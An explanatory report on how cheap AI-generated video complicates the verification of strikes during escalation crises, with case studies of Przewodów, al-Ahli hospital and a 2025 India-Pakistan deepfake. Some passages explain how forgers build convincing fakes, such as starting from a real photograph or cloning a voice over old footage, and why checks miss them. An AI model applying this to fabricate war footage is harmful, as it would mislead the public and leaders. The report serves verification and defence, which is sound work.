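# Cheap synthetic video and the verification of battlefield events in escalation decisions

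## How a battlefield event is verified, and how much time leaders have

In war reporting and intelligence work, verification means using all the available evidence to establish whether an event happened, and where, when and how. It matters most when a state may respond to an attack with force, because a government that responds to a strike that never took place, or blames the wrong party for one that did, can start or widen a war. The problem is much older than AI. In 1939 SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which gave Germany a pretext for invading Poland. In 2017 several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread invented quotations from its emir. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a Brookings Institution paper, cites both as precedents for what AI now makes easier.

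Today the public, and sometimes a minister, first learns of a strike from a phone video on social media. False video is either recycled, meaning real or video-game footage presented as showing a different event, or synthetic, meaning made or substantially altered by a generative AI model. Recycled footage long dominated and is still common, but during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, accounts on both sides shared AI imagery. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, quoted the forensic investigator Emmanuelle Saliba, who called it the first use of generative AI "at scale during a conflict". Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Five days into that war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's team for checking footage, thought it might already hold the record for viral AI fakes, according to the European Broadcasting Union article *AI on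 the frontlines*.

### Four questions about a video

A clip that seems to show a missile hitting an air base raises four questions, and answering one does not settle the next.

Authentication means establishing that a recording is what its source claims and that nobody has altered it. Investigators look for earlier copies online, ask the person who filmed it for the original file, and examine the picture for traces of editing or generation. Finding an earlier copy is the quickest way to expose recycled footage, since the original is usually still online. A synthetic clip has no original to find, so the search finds nothing, as it would for a new and genuine recording.

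Geolocation is finding where a video was filmed by matching what it shows (a bend in the road, a water tower, the line of the hills) to maps and satellite images. Chronolocation is finding when it was filmed, for example from the direction and length of shadows, which give the time of day once the place and date are known. Satellite images help with the date. If a roof is intact in Monday's image and gone in Tuesday's, the damage happened between the two.

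Verifiers have to work out what a clip shows. Smoke over a runway proves there was a fire, but not that a missile caused it or that an aircraft burned rather than a stack of tyres. People argue hardest over clips that are real and correctly located but show only a flash at night.

Attribution means establishing who caused the event. A single clip is rarely enough, because the camera that records the impact almost never records the launch. Investigators need fragments of the weapon, the angle of the damage, radar tracks or intercepted conversations.

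Synthetic video mainly makes the first two questions harder to answer. Google's video tools accept a starting image to guide generation, so a forger can begin with a real photograph of the air base and produce a clip that matches the map. A correct location is therefore weaker evidence than it was when forgers had to reuse old footage from somewhere else. A forger still cannot put a crater into a picture that a satellite company takes the next morning, which is why careful investigators give weight to material from outside the video. Proving a video false does not prove that nothing happened, because a forger can fabricate a clip of a real event.

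### Three kinds of verifier

Governments verify events fastest. They have satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radar that tracks objects in flight, intercepted communications, and reports from their own units. A navy can call a ship to find out whether it is on fire. A fabricated video of an attack on a country's own forces should therefore fool its high command only briefly, provided the high command checks with those forces. Governments know far less about an explosion in a third country, or about why an enemy's building blew up. They may also withhold what they know. A state that fired a missile may prefer silence, and a state that learned what happened from an intercept may keep quiet to protect the source. When it does speak, it often gives outsiders a conclusion without the evidence.

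Open-source investigators are journalists, researchers and volunteers who verify events from publicly available material such as video, maps and commercial satellite images. Their great advantage is that anyone can repeat their work, but they are slower than governments. Several described their current difficulties in *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), a set of interviews about the Iran war from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Sam Dubberley, who directs the technology and investigations division at Human Rights Watch, said of the fakes, "While it doesn't affect our investigations, it slows us down." His team can quickly identify the obvious ones, but it spends time sorting through the volume of material and answering the doubts that the fakes raise about everything else.

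Satellite images were a separate problem in that war. The companies that sell them restricted pictures of the Middle East, which significantly delayed verification, according to Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian. Forgers exploited the shortage. *The Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted AI-generated satellite images of an American radar in Qatar supposedly destroyed by an Iranian drone, and the post drew almost a million views. Investigators who check a video against a satellite image now also have to know where the satellite image came from.

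Courts are the slowest to verify an event and the most thorough. A war-crimes court has years to decide whether a particular person is responsible for a crime. It can question the person who held the camera, hear experts from both sides, and demand the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and when. This process is too slow for a leader who must respond this week, but it affects what investigators do in the first days. Groups such as Human Rights Watch and Bellingcat, an investigative collective, save digital evidence for possible trials. Because of AI, they must now establish whether a file is synthetic or manipulated, as well as where and when it was recorded.

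### What a short war clip costs

In August 2026 Google charged developers about $0.10 per second for video from Gemini Omni Flash at 720p, a resolution good enough for a phone screen. Its cheapest video model, Veo 3.1 Lite, cost $0.05 per second. In November, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced the next version of Omni Flash, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds at a price 30% lower. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry based on Google's pages, puts the new price at about $0.07 per second, or $1.04 for 15 seconds. Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) adds that people without a subscription can try some of the new features free in two other Google products.

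Generating a video also takes little time. It "can take over a minute", according to Google Cloud's developer guide *Generate videos from text prompts*. A forger who makes twelve videos and keeps only the last has spent about twelve dollars and perhaps half an hour.

Commercial providers can refuse a request or close an account. That safeguard weakens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately. Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up, said in November 2026 that it would publish the weights of its MAGI-2 model as soon as possible. *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, showed a 30-second high-definition clip that the model made in a single pass for 15 yuan, about two dollars. The model led an independent ranking of systems that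 turn a still image into video.

Clip length used to reveal fakes. In June 2025, Google's Veo 3 could generate clips of at most eight seconds, and PolitiFact noticed longer fakes made of eight-second clips edited together. A fake generated as one continuous 30-second take doesn't have those cuts.

Synthetic video was much harder to make in 2022. That March, a fabricated video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared briefly on a Ukrainian news site. Byman and colleagues explain that to make a fake of that kind, an operator recorded 15 to 20 minutes of a stand-in, added a photograph and a voice recording of the target, and trained a model for several hours. The operator needed a reasonable background in machine learning and hardware that might cost up to $10,000. The comparison with today is loose, because that method made a known person appear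 to say something and could not produce an explosion. People who wanted false strike footage in 2022 used old video or video game footage, both of which were free.

Forgers can now order footage to fit a claim, which is a larger change than the fall in price. Even Veo 2, an earlier Google model, cost only $0.50 per second when Google set its price, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind sets pricing for Veo 2 AI video generation*. That is about seven times the present rate but still trivial for a state or a determined prankster. In 2022, someone who wanted to show a particular port on fire had to find footage of a similar port fire and hope that nobody recognised it. Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify in March 2026 that work which once needed professional video production now takes minutes. The fakes that BBC Verify had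 found by then, in the first days of the Iran war, had been viewed hundreds of millions of times in total. Some of the makers were motivated by money, since X pays users for popular posts. Copeland, who wrote the BBC's account, reported that X had said it would temporarily suspend people from the payment scheme if they posted unlabelled AI video of armed conflict.

Fakes also differ in who can deny them. Zelenskyy's office disowned the fake surrender video immediately, and he could contradict it himself. A fabricated video of a strike on a warehouse has no such witness, or only one the other side will not believe.

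### Why cheap fakes weaken video as evidence

A leader hears that a strike has taken place and gives the report a 5% chance of being true, perhaps because most such rumours in the past were false. If a video then appears, how much should it change the leader's mind?

How strongly a video supports the claim that a strike happened depends on how often such a video appears after a real strike and how often one appears when there was no strike. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a strike after seeing the video equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

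If a video follows 80% of real strikes and a false one appears in 4% of cases without a strike, the likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20. A leader who puts the chance of a strike at 5% before seeing a video starts with odds of 1 to 19. The video raises those odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. If fakes become so easy to make that one appears in 60% of cases without a strike, the ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.33. The video then raises the odds only to 1.33 to 19, a probability of about 6.6%.

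Out of 1,000 such reports, 50 concern real strikes and 950 do not. The real strikes produce 40 videos in either case, but the number of false videos rises from 38 to 570.

| Situation | Videos of real strikes | False videos | Likelihood ratio | Belief if a video appears | Belief if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes in 4% of cases without a strike | 40 | 38 | 20 | 51% | 1.1% |
| Fakes in 60% of cases without a strike | 40 | 570 | 1.33 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
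| Fakes in 60%, after investigators discard nine in ten fakes and, by mistake, one real video in twenty | 38 | 57 | 12.7 | 40% | 1.3% |

People tend to overlook the loss shown in the last column. When fakes are rare, the absence of video suggests there was probably no strike, but this evidence weakens when fakes are common. The bottom row shows the effect of verification. Investigators who catch most of the fakes restore most of the video's value, to 40% compared with the original 51%, but the leader gets that benefit only after they finish.

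These percentages are illustrative. Counts of views, such as the BBC's, show how many people saw fakes but do not measure how often a fake accompanies a non-event. The 60% rate is also more plausible for a vague claim ("missiles have hit Tel Aviv") than for a precise one about a named building at a named hour, since a forger has to anticipate the precise claim or make a video quickly after it appears. The result also depends heavily on the leader's starting belief. During an open exchange of fire, the leader might begin at 50%, and then even the weak ratio of 1.33 raises belief to 57%, while the strong one raises it to 95%.

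Events in June 2025 suggest that the rate of fakes also changes with time after an attack. After the first Israeli strikes on Tehran, fact-checkers looked for recycled footage and found none, because residents had flooded social media with genuine pictures. *The first AI war*, an article from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that AI-generated scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv followed within about a day, once Iran had retaliated. If this pattern held generally, the earliest videos would be the most trustworthy, but this is one episode, and generating video has become cheaper since.

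More videos do not necessarily help. Ten clips of the same strike from ten strangers should count for far more than one if they are independent, but one person with a video generator can now make all ten. According to TrustList, Google's current model accepts up to six reference images to keep a subject consistent from shot to shot. Evidence of a different type helps more. If a radar detects 90% of real strikes and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases, its likelihood ratio is 90. A detection would then raise the leader's estimate of the probability that the strike happened from 6.6% to about 86%, as long as whatever might have produced a fake video would not also trigger the radar.

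The same doubt can protect the guilty. Because people know that fakes exist, a person can gain an advantage by calling real evidence fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend, and it requires no forgery. In Tehran in June 2025, some people dismissed a photograph of a corpse in the rubble as a picture from Syria, but it was real and had been taken in Tehran.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time leaders have, or believe they have, before they must respond. Missile flight time sets the shortest windows. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detecting and confirming the launch uses up part of that time, so a president who wants to act before impact has minutes to decide and relies on satellites and radar under a set warning procedure. Social media video does not, or at least should not, play a part in decisions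 made that quickly.

Politics sets the timing of retaliation. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India bombed a site in Pakistan twelve days later, on 26 February. That is ample time for open-source investigators to check a video, and governments can do so much faster. The difficult period is from a few hours to perhaps two days after an event, when leaders have to decide whether to raise an alert, intercept an aircraft or make a public accusation while investigators are still working.

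Leaders can often extend the time they have to decide. A retaliatory strike seldom becomes impossible overnight, although the target may move and the attacker may lose the advantage of surprise. Leaders have less time when they believe that the public or an ally will not wait. A video with millions of views strengthens that belief whether or not it is genuine, and can do so even when leaders privately know it is false.

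Incidents can be compared by when five things happened: the event itself, the first public claim about it, leaders' main decision, a government privately learning what had happened, and the first reliable public finding. Verification time is the time from the event to a well-supported finding. Disclosure delay is the time between a government learning what happened and saying so.

The decision window, the verification time and the disclosure delay can differ widely, as an accident from before synthetic war video was common shows. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The general in command said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault. By 9 January open-source investigators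 had matched a video of the missile's impact to a town near the airport, and Canada's prime minister had announced that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile. On 11 January Iran admitted shooting down the plane, and the general then said he had informed the authorities on the day of the crash. The decision window was therefore ten seconds, the verification time under two days, and the disclosure delay three days. The disclosure delay is often the hardest to establish, because it depends on an admission, a leak or an inquiry, and some governments never provide one.

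## Two explosions whose cause was disputed: Przewodów in 2022 and al-Ahli hospital in 2023

In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów in Poland, a NATO member, and a major news agency reported that Russia had fired it. In October 2023 an explosion killed many people sheltering at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, and Palestinian and Israeli officials blamed each other's side. Synthetic video caused neither dispute, so both cases give a baseline for the later ones, in which investigators also had to deal with fabricated footage.

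### Przewodów: the first 21 hours

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired more than 90 missiles and drones at Ukraine. At about 15:40 Polish time something exploded at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. A Polish radio station reported that stray rockets had landed there, and Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki called an urgent meeting of the government's security committee.

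Four hours after the explosion, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a claim that alarmed the rest of the world. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs how this happened from AP's internal messages. At 19:32 Polish time a reporter told colleagues that the claim came from a senior US intelligence official. An editor asked whether AP needed a second source. The reporter replied that the decision was above his pay grade and that he was at a doctor's appointment. Another editor, who wrongly believed that a senior manager had vetted the source for this story, sent the alert at 19:41. AP withdrew the story the next day and later fired the reporter. According to Semafor, the tip may have accurately described what officials believed at the time. If so, the most dangerous false claim of the evening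 came from someone with access to intelligence, whom most editors would trust far more than an anonymous phone video.

The claim was dangerous because Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Article 4, a much milder step, lets a member call the allies together when it believes its security is threatened. That evening Poland raised the readiness of some military units and discussed Article 4 with NATO. Ukraine's President Zelenskyy said in his nightly address that Russian missiles had hit Poland and called it a significant escalation. Russia's defence ministry denied the claim.

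Poland's leaders were more careful. The foreign ministry said that the missile was "Russian-made", and President Andrzej Duda said that there was no conclusive evidence of who had launched it. Notes from Poland (2022) pointed out that, given this wording, the missile could have been an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile that Ukraine also uses. Duda spoke that night to Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, and they made the main decision of the crisis, which was to wait for the investigation.

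President Joe Biden, who was at a summit in Bali, called an emergency meeting of the G7 and NATO leaders there. He spoke to reporters at 9:53 a.m. local time (02:53 in Poland), about 11 hours after the explosion (White House, 2022). Asked whether it was too early to say that the missile had come from Russia, he said that preliminary information contested that and that the trajectory made it unlikely. Three US officials then told AP that Ukrainian forces had probably fired the missile at an incoming Russian one (Fortune, 2022).

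NATO ambassadors met the next morning. NATO scheduled Stoltenberg's press conference for about 12:30, some 21 hours after the explosion (NATO, 2022). According to NATO's transcript, he said the cause was likely a Ukrainian air-defence missile, nothing indicated a deliberate attack, and no ally had asked for an Article 4 meeting. He added that it was "not Ukraine's fault", since Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian barrage.

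### The evidence from Przewodów

Radar data made the quick answer possible. A NATO aircraft monitoring the war from Polish airspace tracked the missile that afternoon, and a NATO official told CNN that the alliance and Poland had received the radar tracks. Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO aircraft tracked missile that crossed into Poland* (2022) relayed the official's account before dawn on 16 November. The official did not say where the missile was launched, but a radar track would let analysts judge, as Biden did, that its path did not lead back to Russia.

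Radio Lublin (2022) reported that by Wednesday Polish investigators had found the remains of an S-300 missile and were scanning the site in 3D, and that American experts had been there. The remains did not show who fired the missile, because Russia and Ukraine both use the S-300. In September 2023 the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that experts had ruled out launches from Russia and Belarus because both were out of range. The missile could fly no more than 90 km, and Belarus is 150 km from the village. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) summarises the account. The missile should have destroyed itself in the air after missing its target, and the investigators did not know why it hadn't.

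Ukraine denied responsibility. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the idea of a Ukrainian missile a Russian conspiracy theory, and Zelenskyy said he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian. On 17 November Zelenskyy softened this, saying he did not know what had happened. Meanwhile, CNN reported that the Ukrainian military had told the United States and its allies that it had been trying to intercept a Russian missile near the site. Asked in 2025 whether Zelenskyy had pressed him to say the missile was Russian, Duda replied "you could say that" and added that he saw it as an attempt to draw Poland into the war. Such pressure could work only if Poland had no evidence of its own.

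The public got much less evidence than governments did. Stoltenberg declined to discuss details, so on 16 November outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust. It was credible because it went against NATO's own interests, clearing an adversary and embarrassing a country that NATO was arming. The full investigation took another ten months. According to an official reply to a question in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, investigators collected missile debris, interviewed dozens of witnesses and obtained data from the air operations centre in Warsaw. On 28 September 2023 Justice Minister Zbigniew Ziobro said that the inquiry had "categorically" established that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023). He also regretted Ukraine's lack of cooperation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's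 *Ukrainian missile fell in Przewodów in 2022* (2023). The finding matched the one that NATO had announced within a day. Like the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan eight months earlier, the one that hit Przewodów was not fired as an attack on the country where it landed.

Poland faced a similar question in July 2026, when a missile landed deep inside the country during a Russian attack on Ukraine. This time Poland blamed Russia within the day. Harvey, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Poland blames Russia for firing missile into its territory* that NATO and Poland had scrambled aircraft. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said everything pointed to a Kh-101 cruise missile, although the investigation was still open, according to European Pravda's *NATO comments on violation of Polish airspace by Kh-101 missile* (2026). Only Russia fires the Kh-101, so if the identification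 is right, Russia fired the missile.

### Al-Ahli: the first hours

At 18:59 on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion hit the courtyard of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Local reports appeared within about 20 minutes. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike. International media reported more than 500 dead, mistranslating a statement about more than 500 victims, which included the injured. The ministry later reported 471 dead and 342 injured.

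Other estimates of the death toll were lower. The director of al-Shifa Hospital, which received the victims, put it at about 250. American intelligence put it at the low end of 100 to 300, according to Reuters' *Human Rights Watch says rocket misfire likely cause of deadly Gaza hospital blast*. Nobody outside Gaza has confirmed a total.

On the evening of the explosion, Biden was about to fly to the region, where he was due to meet King Abdullah II of Jordan, Egypt's president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi and the Palestinian president Mahmoud Abbas in Amman. Abbas withdrew in protest, and Jordan cancelled the summit within hours. Crowds in Jordan tried to storm the Israeli embassy, and protests followed in the West Bank, Lebanon, Turkey and elsewhere. No one had yet published an analysis of the crater, which journalists could not photograph in daylight until the next morning.

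Israel's first statements conflicted. Its foreign ministry initially suggested, according to Doha News, that weapons stored in the hospital had exploded. It then blamed a failed rocket that Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, had fired at Israel. The Israeli military cited three main kinds of evidence for the rocket explanation. It said radar showed a barrage of rockets launched from southwest of the hospital at the relevant time. It released a recording it described as a phone call between Hamas members discussing the failed rocket. It also pointed to footage from a live Al Jazeera broadcast in which a light rises over Gaza and bursts seconds before the explosion at the hospital.

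The recording was the only item whose authenticity was seriously questioned. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) reports that two Arabic-speaking journalists told Britain's Channel 4 that the speakers' language made it sound fake. Channel 4 also noticed that the two people on the phone said the rocket was launched from a cemetery near the hospital, while Israel's diagram showed a launch site much farther away. Neither point proves a forgery, since the speakers may have been wrong about where the rocket came from. But the recording persuaded few people who did not already trust the army that released it.

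The United States sided with Israel on 18 October, the day after the explosion. A National Security Council spokesperson said the US view was based on "overhead imagery, intercepts and open source information", according to VPM, a public broadcaster in Virginia. France, Britain and Canada later reached the same view from their own intelligence.

### A genuine video of an unrelated explosion

The Al Jazeera footage was genuine and came from a live broadcast, so its time was known to the second. NPR (2023) confirmed the day after the explosion that the videos of the blast showed the hospital. Investigators had established authenticity, location and time within a day, but they misidentified the light in the sky and took a week or more to correct the mistake.

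The burst was hard to locate because a single camera records the direction of a light but not its distance. A light that appears 20 degrees above the horizon could be 1 km up and just under 3 km away, or 5 km up and nearly 14 km away. In the dark, with nothing to show scale, viewers placed the burst above the hospital because the explosion at the hospital came next. On 21 October AP, CNN and the Wall Street Journal all published analyses that treated the light as a rocket from Gaza breaking up.

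A second camera makes it possible to locate an object in the sky, because the two lines of sight cross at one point. *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (Toler, Willis and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, synchronised several videos and found that the object had taken off from Israel and exploded near the border. The Daily Beast's summary puts that explosion about two miles from the hospital. In November AP revised its analysis after obtaining footage from Bat Yam, a town south of Tel Aviv, that showed the object much farther from the hospital than it had first appeared.

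Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* sets out the calculation in the most detail. The group, based at Goldsmiths, University of London, matched a phone video from Gaza City with one from a fixed camera in Tel Aviv and traced the object frame by frame. It took off near a known launch site for Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system and turned twice in flight, which guided interceptors can do but unguided rockets normally do not. It exploded 5 km up and 5.7 km from the hospital. Debris takes about 31 seconds to fall from that height, but the explosion at the hospital came eight seconds after the object exploded. To cover the distance in that time, a fragment would have had to average more than 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound.

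Experts still disagreed. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The Washington Post (*A barrage and a midair explosion*, 2023) that the footage showed a rocket motor changing course violently and then breaking up. He took the turn as a sign of control failure, while Forensic Architecture took it as a sign of guidance. The triangulation is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on judging how a failing rocket moves.

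The footage would have been weak evidence even without this error. Within the same few minutes, Palestinian groups were firing rockets, Israel was intercepting them and Israeli aircraft were bombing nearby districts. A flash in the sky shortly before the explosion was therefore about equally likely whichever side was to blame (a likelihood ratio close to one).

### What the later analyses found

Human Rights Watch (2023) published its findings on 26 November, 40 days after the al-Ahli explosion. It had no access to the site and relied on videos, photographs, satellite images, five witnesses and outside experts. It concluded that a rocket of the kind Palestinian groups commonly use had apparently hit the courtyard. It called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely" and did not determine who had launched the rocket.

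The crater was the main reason for suspecting a stray rocket at al-Ahli hospital. Human Rights Watch measured it from photographs at about 90 by 60 cm and no more than 40 cm deep, far too small for the large bombs that Israel was dropping on Gaza. In a video filmed 160 metres away, the sound before the impact was that of a munition with a motor, which artillery shells and falling bombs do not have. The fireball and the burnt cars suggested burning rocket fuel, perhaps spread by petrol or cooking gas at the site. A barrage of rockets had been fired from about 5 km to the southwest 43 seconds earlier, which gave a stray one time to reach the hospital. But the rockets are visible only for their first seconds of flight, so nobody could follow one to the courtyard.

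Forensic Architecture disputed the role of fuel in this explanation. It tracked all 17 visible rockets in that barrage and found that their motors burned for similar distances and the rockets reached similar speeds before going dark about 4 km from the hospital. It concluded that they had used up their fuel. If so, none of them could have caused a fire by spilling it. This is a serious objection to Israel's account, which named that barrage and said that fuel had done most of the damage. It is a weaker objection to the broader idea that a stray rocket caused the explosion, since the French newspaper Le Monde found that several rockets had been launched from at least two sites in Gaza beforehand, and the hospital car park held other things that could burn. Forensic Architecture described what happened as inconclusive.

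Accounts of the victims' injuries also conflicted. A nurse at al-Shifa told Human Rights Watch that most of the wounded had second- or third-degree burns. Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was operating at al-Ahli that night, later told Forensic Architecture that most of the injuries he saw came from fragments. Both may be right, because they treated different patients. Audio analysis did not settle the munition's direction of flight. The research group Earshot told Channel 4 that it had come from the east, but an acoustic expert who examined the recording for CNN said that it could not show direction.

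| Analysis | The light in the sky | What hit the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AP, 21 October, revised in November | First a rocket from Gaza, then an object too far away to matter | Most likely a Palestinian rocket |
| Toler and colleagues, 24 October | A projectile launched from Israel | Unresolved; a failed Palestinian rocket plausible |
| The Washington Post, 26 October | Apparently an Israeli interceptor | Not an air strike or an artillery shell, according to its experts |
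| Human Rights Watch, 26 November | Probably an Israeli interceptor | Apparently a rocket; launcher not established |
| Forensic Architecture, February 2024 | An Israeli interceptor | Inconclusive; not fuel from the 17 rockets |

By the end of 2023 the main investigators agreed that the light was unrelated to the explosion, which removed Israel's most widely broadcast evidence. Most of them still thought a Palestinian rocket was the most likely cause. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties and worked on identifying the dead, summarizes the investigations the same way. Critics thought this consensus had formed too easily. In Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth*, an interview about open-source work in Gaza, the interviewee argued that even the New York Times felt obliged to concede something to the rocket theory while disproving the theory's best-known evidence. He also objected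 that doubt about this one explosion made people question every other reported strike.

Fragments of the weapon would probably settle what caused the explosion. A photograph taken that evening shows a Gaza police bomb-disposal unit working at the crater, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that officials had taken all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show it to the world, but another, Ghazi Hamad, later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch did not find this convincing, because large parts of a munition usually survive. If the fragments were Israeli, Hamas would have had a strong reason to display them, so its failure to do so supports the rocket explanation. It is not proof, because investigators were working under bombardment and evidence may have been lost.

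### Why one dispute ended and the other did not

| | Przewodów (Polish time) | Al-Ahli (Gaza time) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 15 November 2022, about 15:40 | 17 October 2023, 18:59 |
| First prominent public claim of blame | 19:41, AP alert blaming Russian missiles | The same evening, Gaza's health ministry blaming Israel |
| Leaders' main decision | Late that evening: raise readiness and wait for the investigation | That evening: Abbas withdraws and Jordan cancels the summit |
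| A government privately learns the cause | By 02:53 on 16 November at the latest | Unknown; the United States had formed a view by 18 October |
| First reliable public finding | 16 November, about 12:30 | 24 October for the light; 26 November for the probable type of weapon; none for the launcher |

Verification took 21 hours in Poland. For al-Ahli, it took 40 days to identify a probable type of weapon, and nobody has publicly proved who launched it. American intelligence agencies had a view within about a day in both cases. A faster American assessment would probably have changed little in Amman, because the United States was Israel's main ally and published almost none of its evidence. Abbas could hardly have told an angry public to wait for the American assessment, and he might not have believed it himself.

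The two cases also differed in who controlled the evidence. Poland controlled the site, its allies owned the radar, and they shared what they had. In Gaza, the authorities that blamed Israel held the fragments, and Israel held the radar data and the intercepted calls, so each side could release only what helped it. Human Rights Watch asked both to publish everything, but a month after the explosion neither had done so.

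Poland could also delay its decision more easily than Abbas and King Abdullah could. It lost almost nothing by holding off on Article 4 overnight, since it had raised its readiness and could still call the allies together in the morning. Abbas and King Abdullah had to decide whether to meet Biden the next day while crowds were already in the streets. The summit might have gone badly even if everyone had known that a stray rocket was to blame, but they gave up a meeting on the war before anyone could have told them what caused the explosion.

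The disclosure delay for Przewodów was at most 11 hours, the time between the radar track and Biden's remark. It was probably shorter, because analysts needed part of the night to interpret the data. Nobody can calculate the delay for al-Ahli, because no Palestinian group has said that one of its rockets failed and no Israeli unit has said that it fired.

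## India and Pakistan, May 2025: false footage in a crisis between nuclear powers

The Przewodów and al-Ahli cases each involved a single explosion. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, struck each other for four days, and reports of strikes that never happened spread alongside news of the real ones.

### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, and Pakistan denied it. For the next two weeks the two governments relied mostly on diplomatic and economic measures, though their troops exchanged fire in Kashmir.

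Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. It called them terrorist infrastructure and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a working paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, found evidence for up to four. On each of the next two nights Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in return.

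The fighting was worst on the night of 9–10 May. India struck at least eleven sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles as well as drones. Officers on both sides agreed a ceasefire by telephone on the afternoon of 10 May, after American diplomats had pressed for one. Fewer than 200 people had died, but the fighting was the most severe between the two countries since 1971.

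### The spokesman's false admission

On 8 May a 97-second video began to spread on X and WhatsApp. It falsely showed Lt Gen Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, telling reporters that two JF-17 fighters "were lost during active duty" and then, in Urdu, calling the loss an emotional blow.

The Indian fact-checking site Alt News noticed that the lips in the video did not quite match the words. It searched the web for individual frames from it and found a recording of a press conference that Chaudhry had given on 27 December 2024. The same journalists sat in the same order, wearing the same clothes. The forger had kept the picture, added a cloned voice and altered the mouth to fit. A commercial detection tool rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated but the picture only 3%, so anyone who tested only the picture would probably have judged the video real.

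Other fact-checkers independently reached the same conclusion. Soch Fact Check (2025), a Pakistani group, reviewed the spokesman's press conferences since the Pahalgam attack and found no such statement. The Indian group BOOM sent the clip to Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who confirmed that the voice was artificial and out of sync with the mouth. BOOM published his finding at 1:15 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, in Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*.

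Urdu speakers could check the video more quickly. According to *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025), Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, called the lip movements nearly perfect and said that only the dialect and some words that Indians typically mispronounce in Urdu gave the video away. In the video, the general also says "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its own attack and a name Pakistani officials had little reason to use. Both clues suggest an Indian author, but they are far from enough to establish who made the video, and the fact-checkers did not identify its maker.

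The forger had reused real footage, so the video was easier to expose than a wholly synthetic explosion would have been. Chaudhry also appeared on camera that same day. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) reported that he had claimed the destruction of 25 Indian drones and admitted no lost jets. The newspaper cited an open-source account, OSINTWarfare, which had warned on 8 May that the clip seemed altered. It thought the forger had used footage from that day's briefing, but the clip matches the December recording.

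An open-source account warned about the video the same day, but Indian news organisations had already run the story. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles saying that Pakistan had admitted the losses. Alt News found that the Times of India later rewrote its article and the others took theirs down.

By 14 May, the two most popular copies of the video on X had about 825,000 and 365,000 views, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Neither had a Community Note, a correction that X users can add to a post. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, reported that people had "shared" the video nearly 700,000 times before Bellingcat exposed it. They probably meant views, since the figure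 is so close to the view counts.

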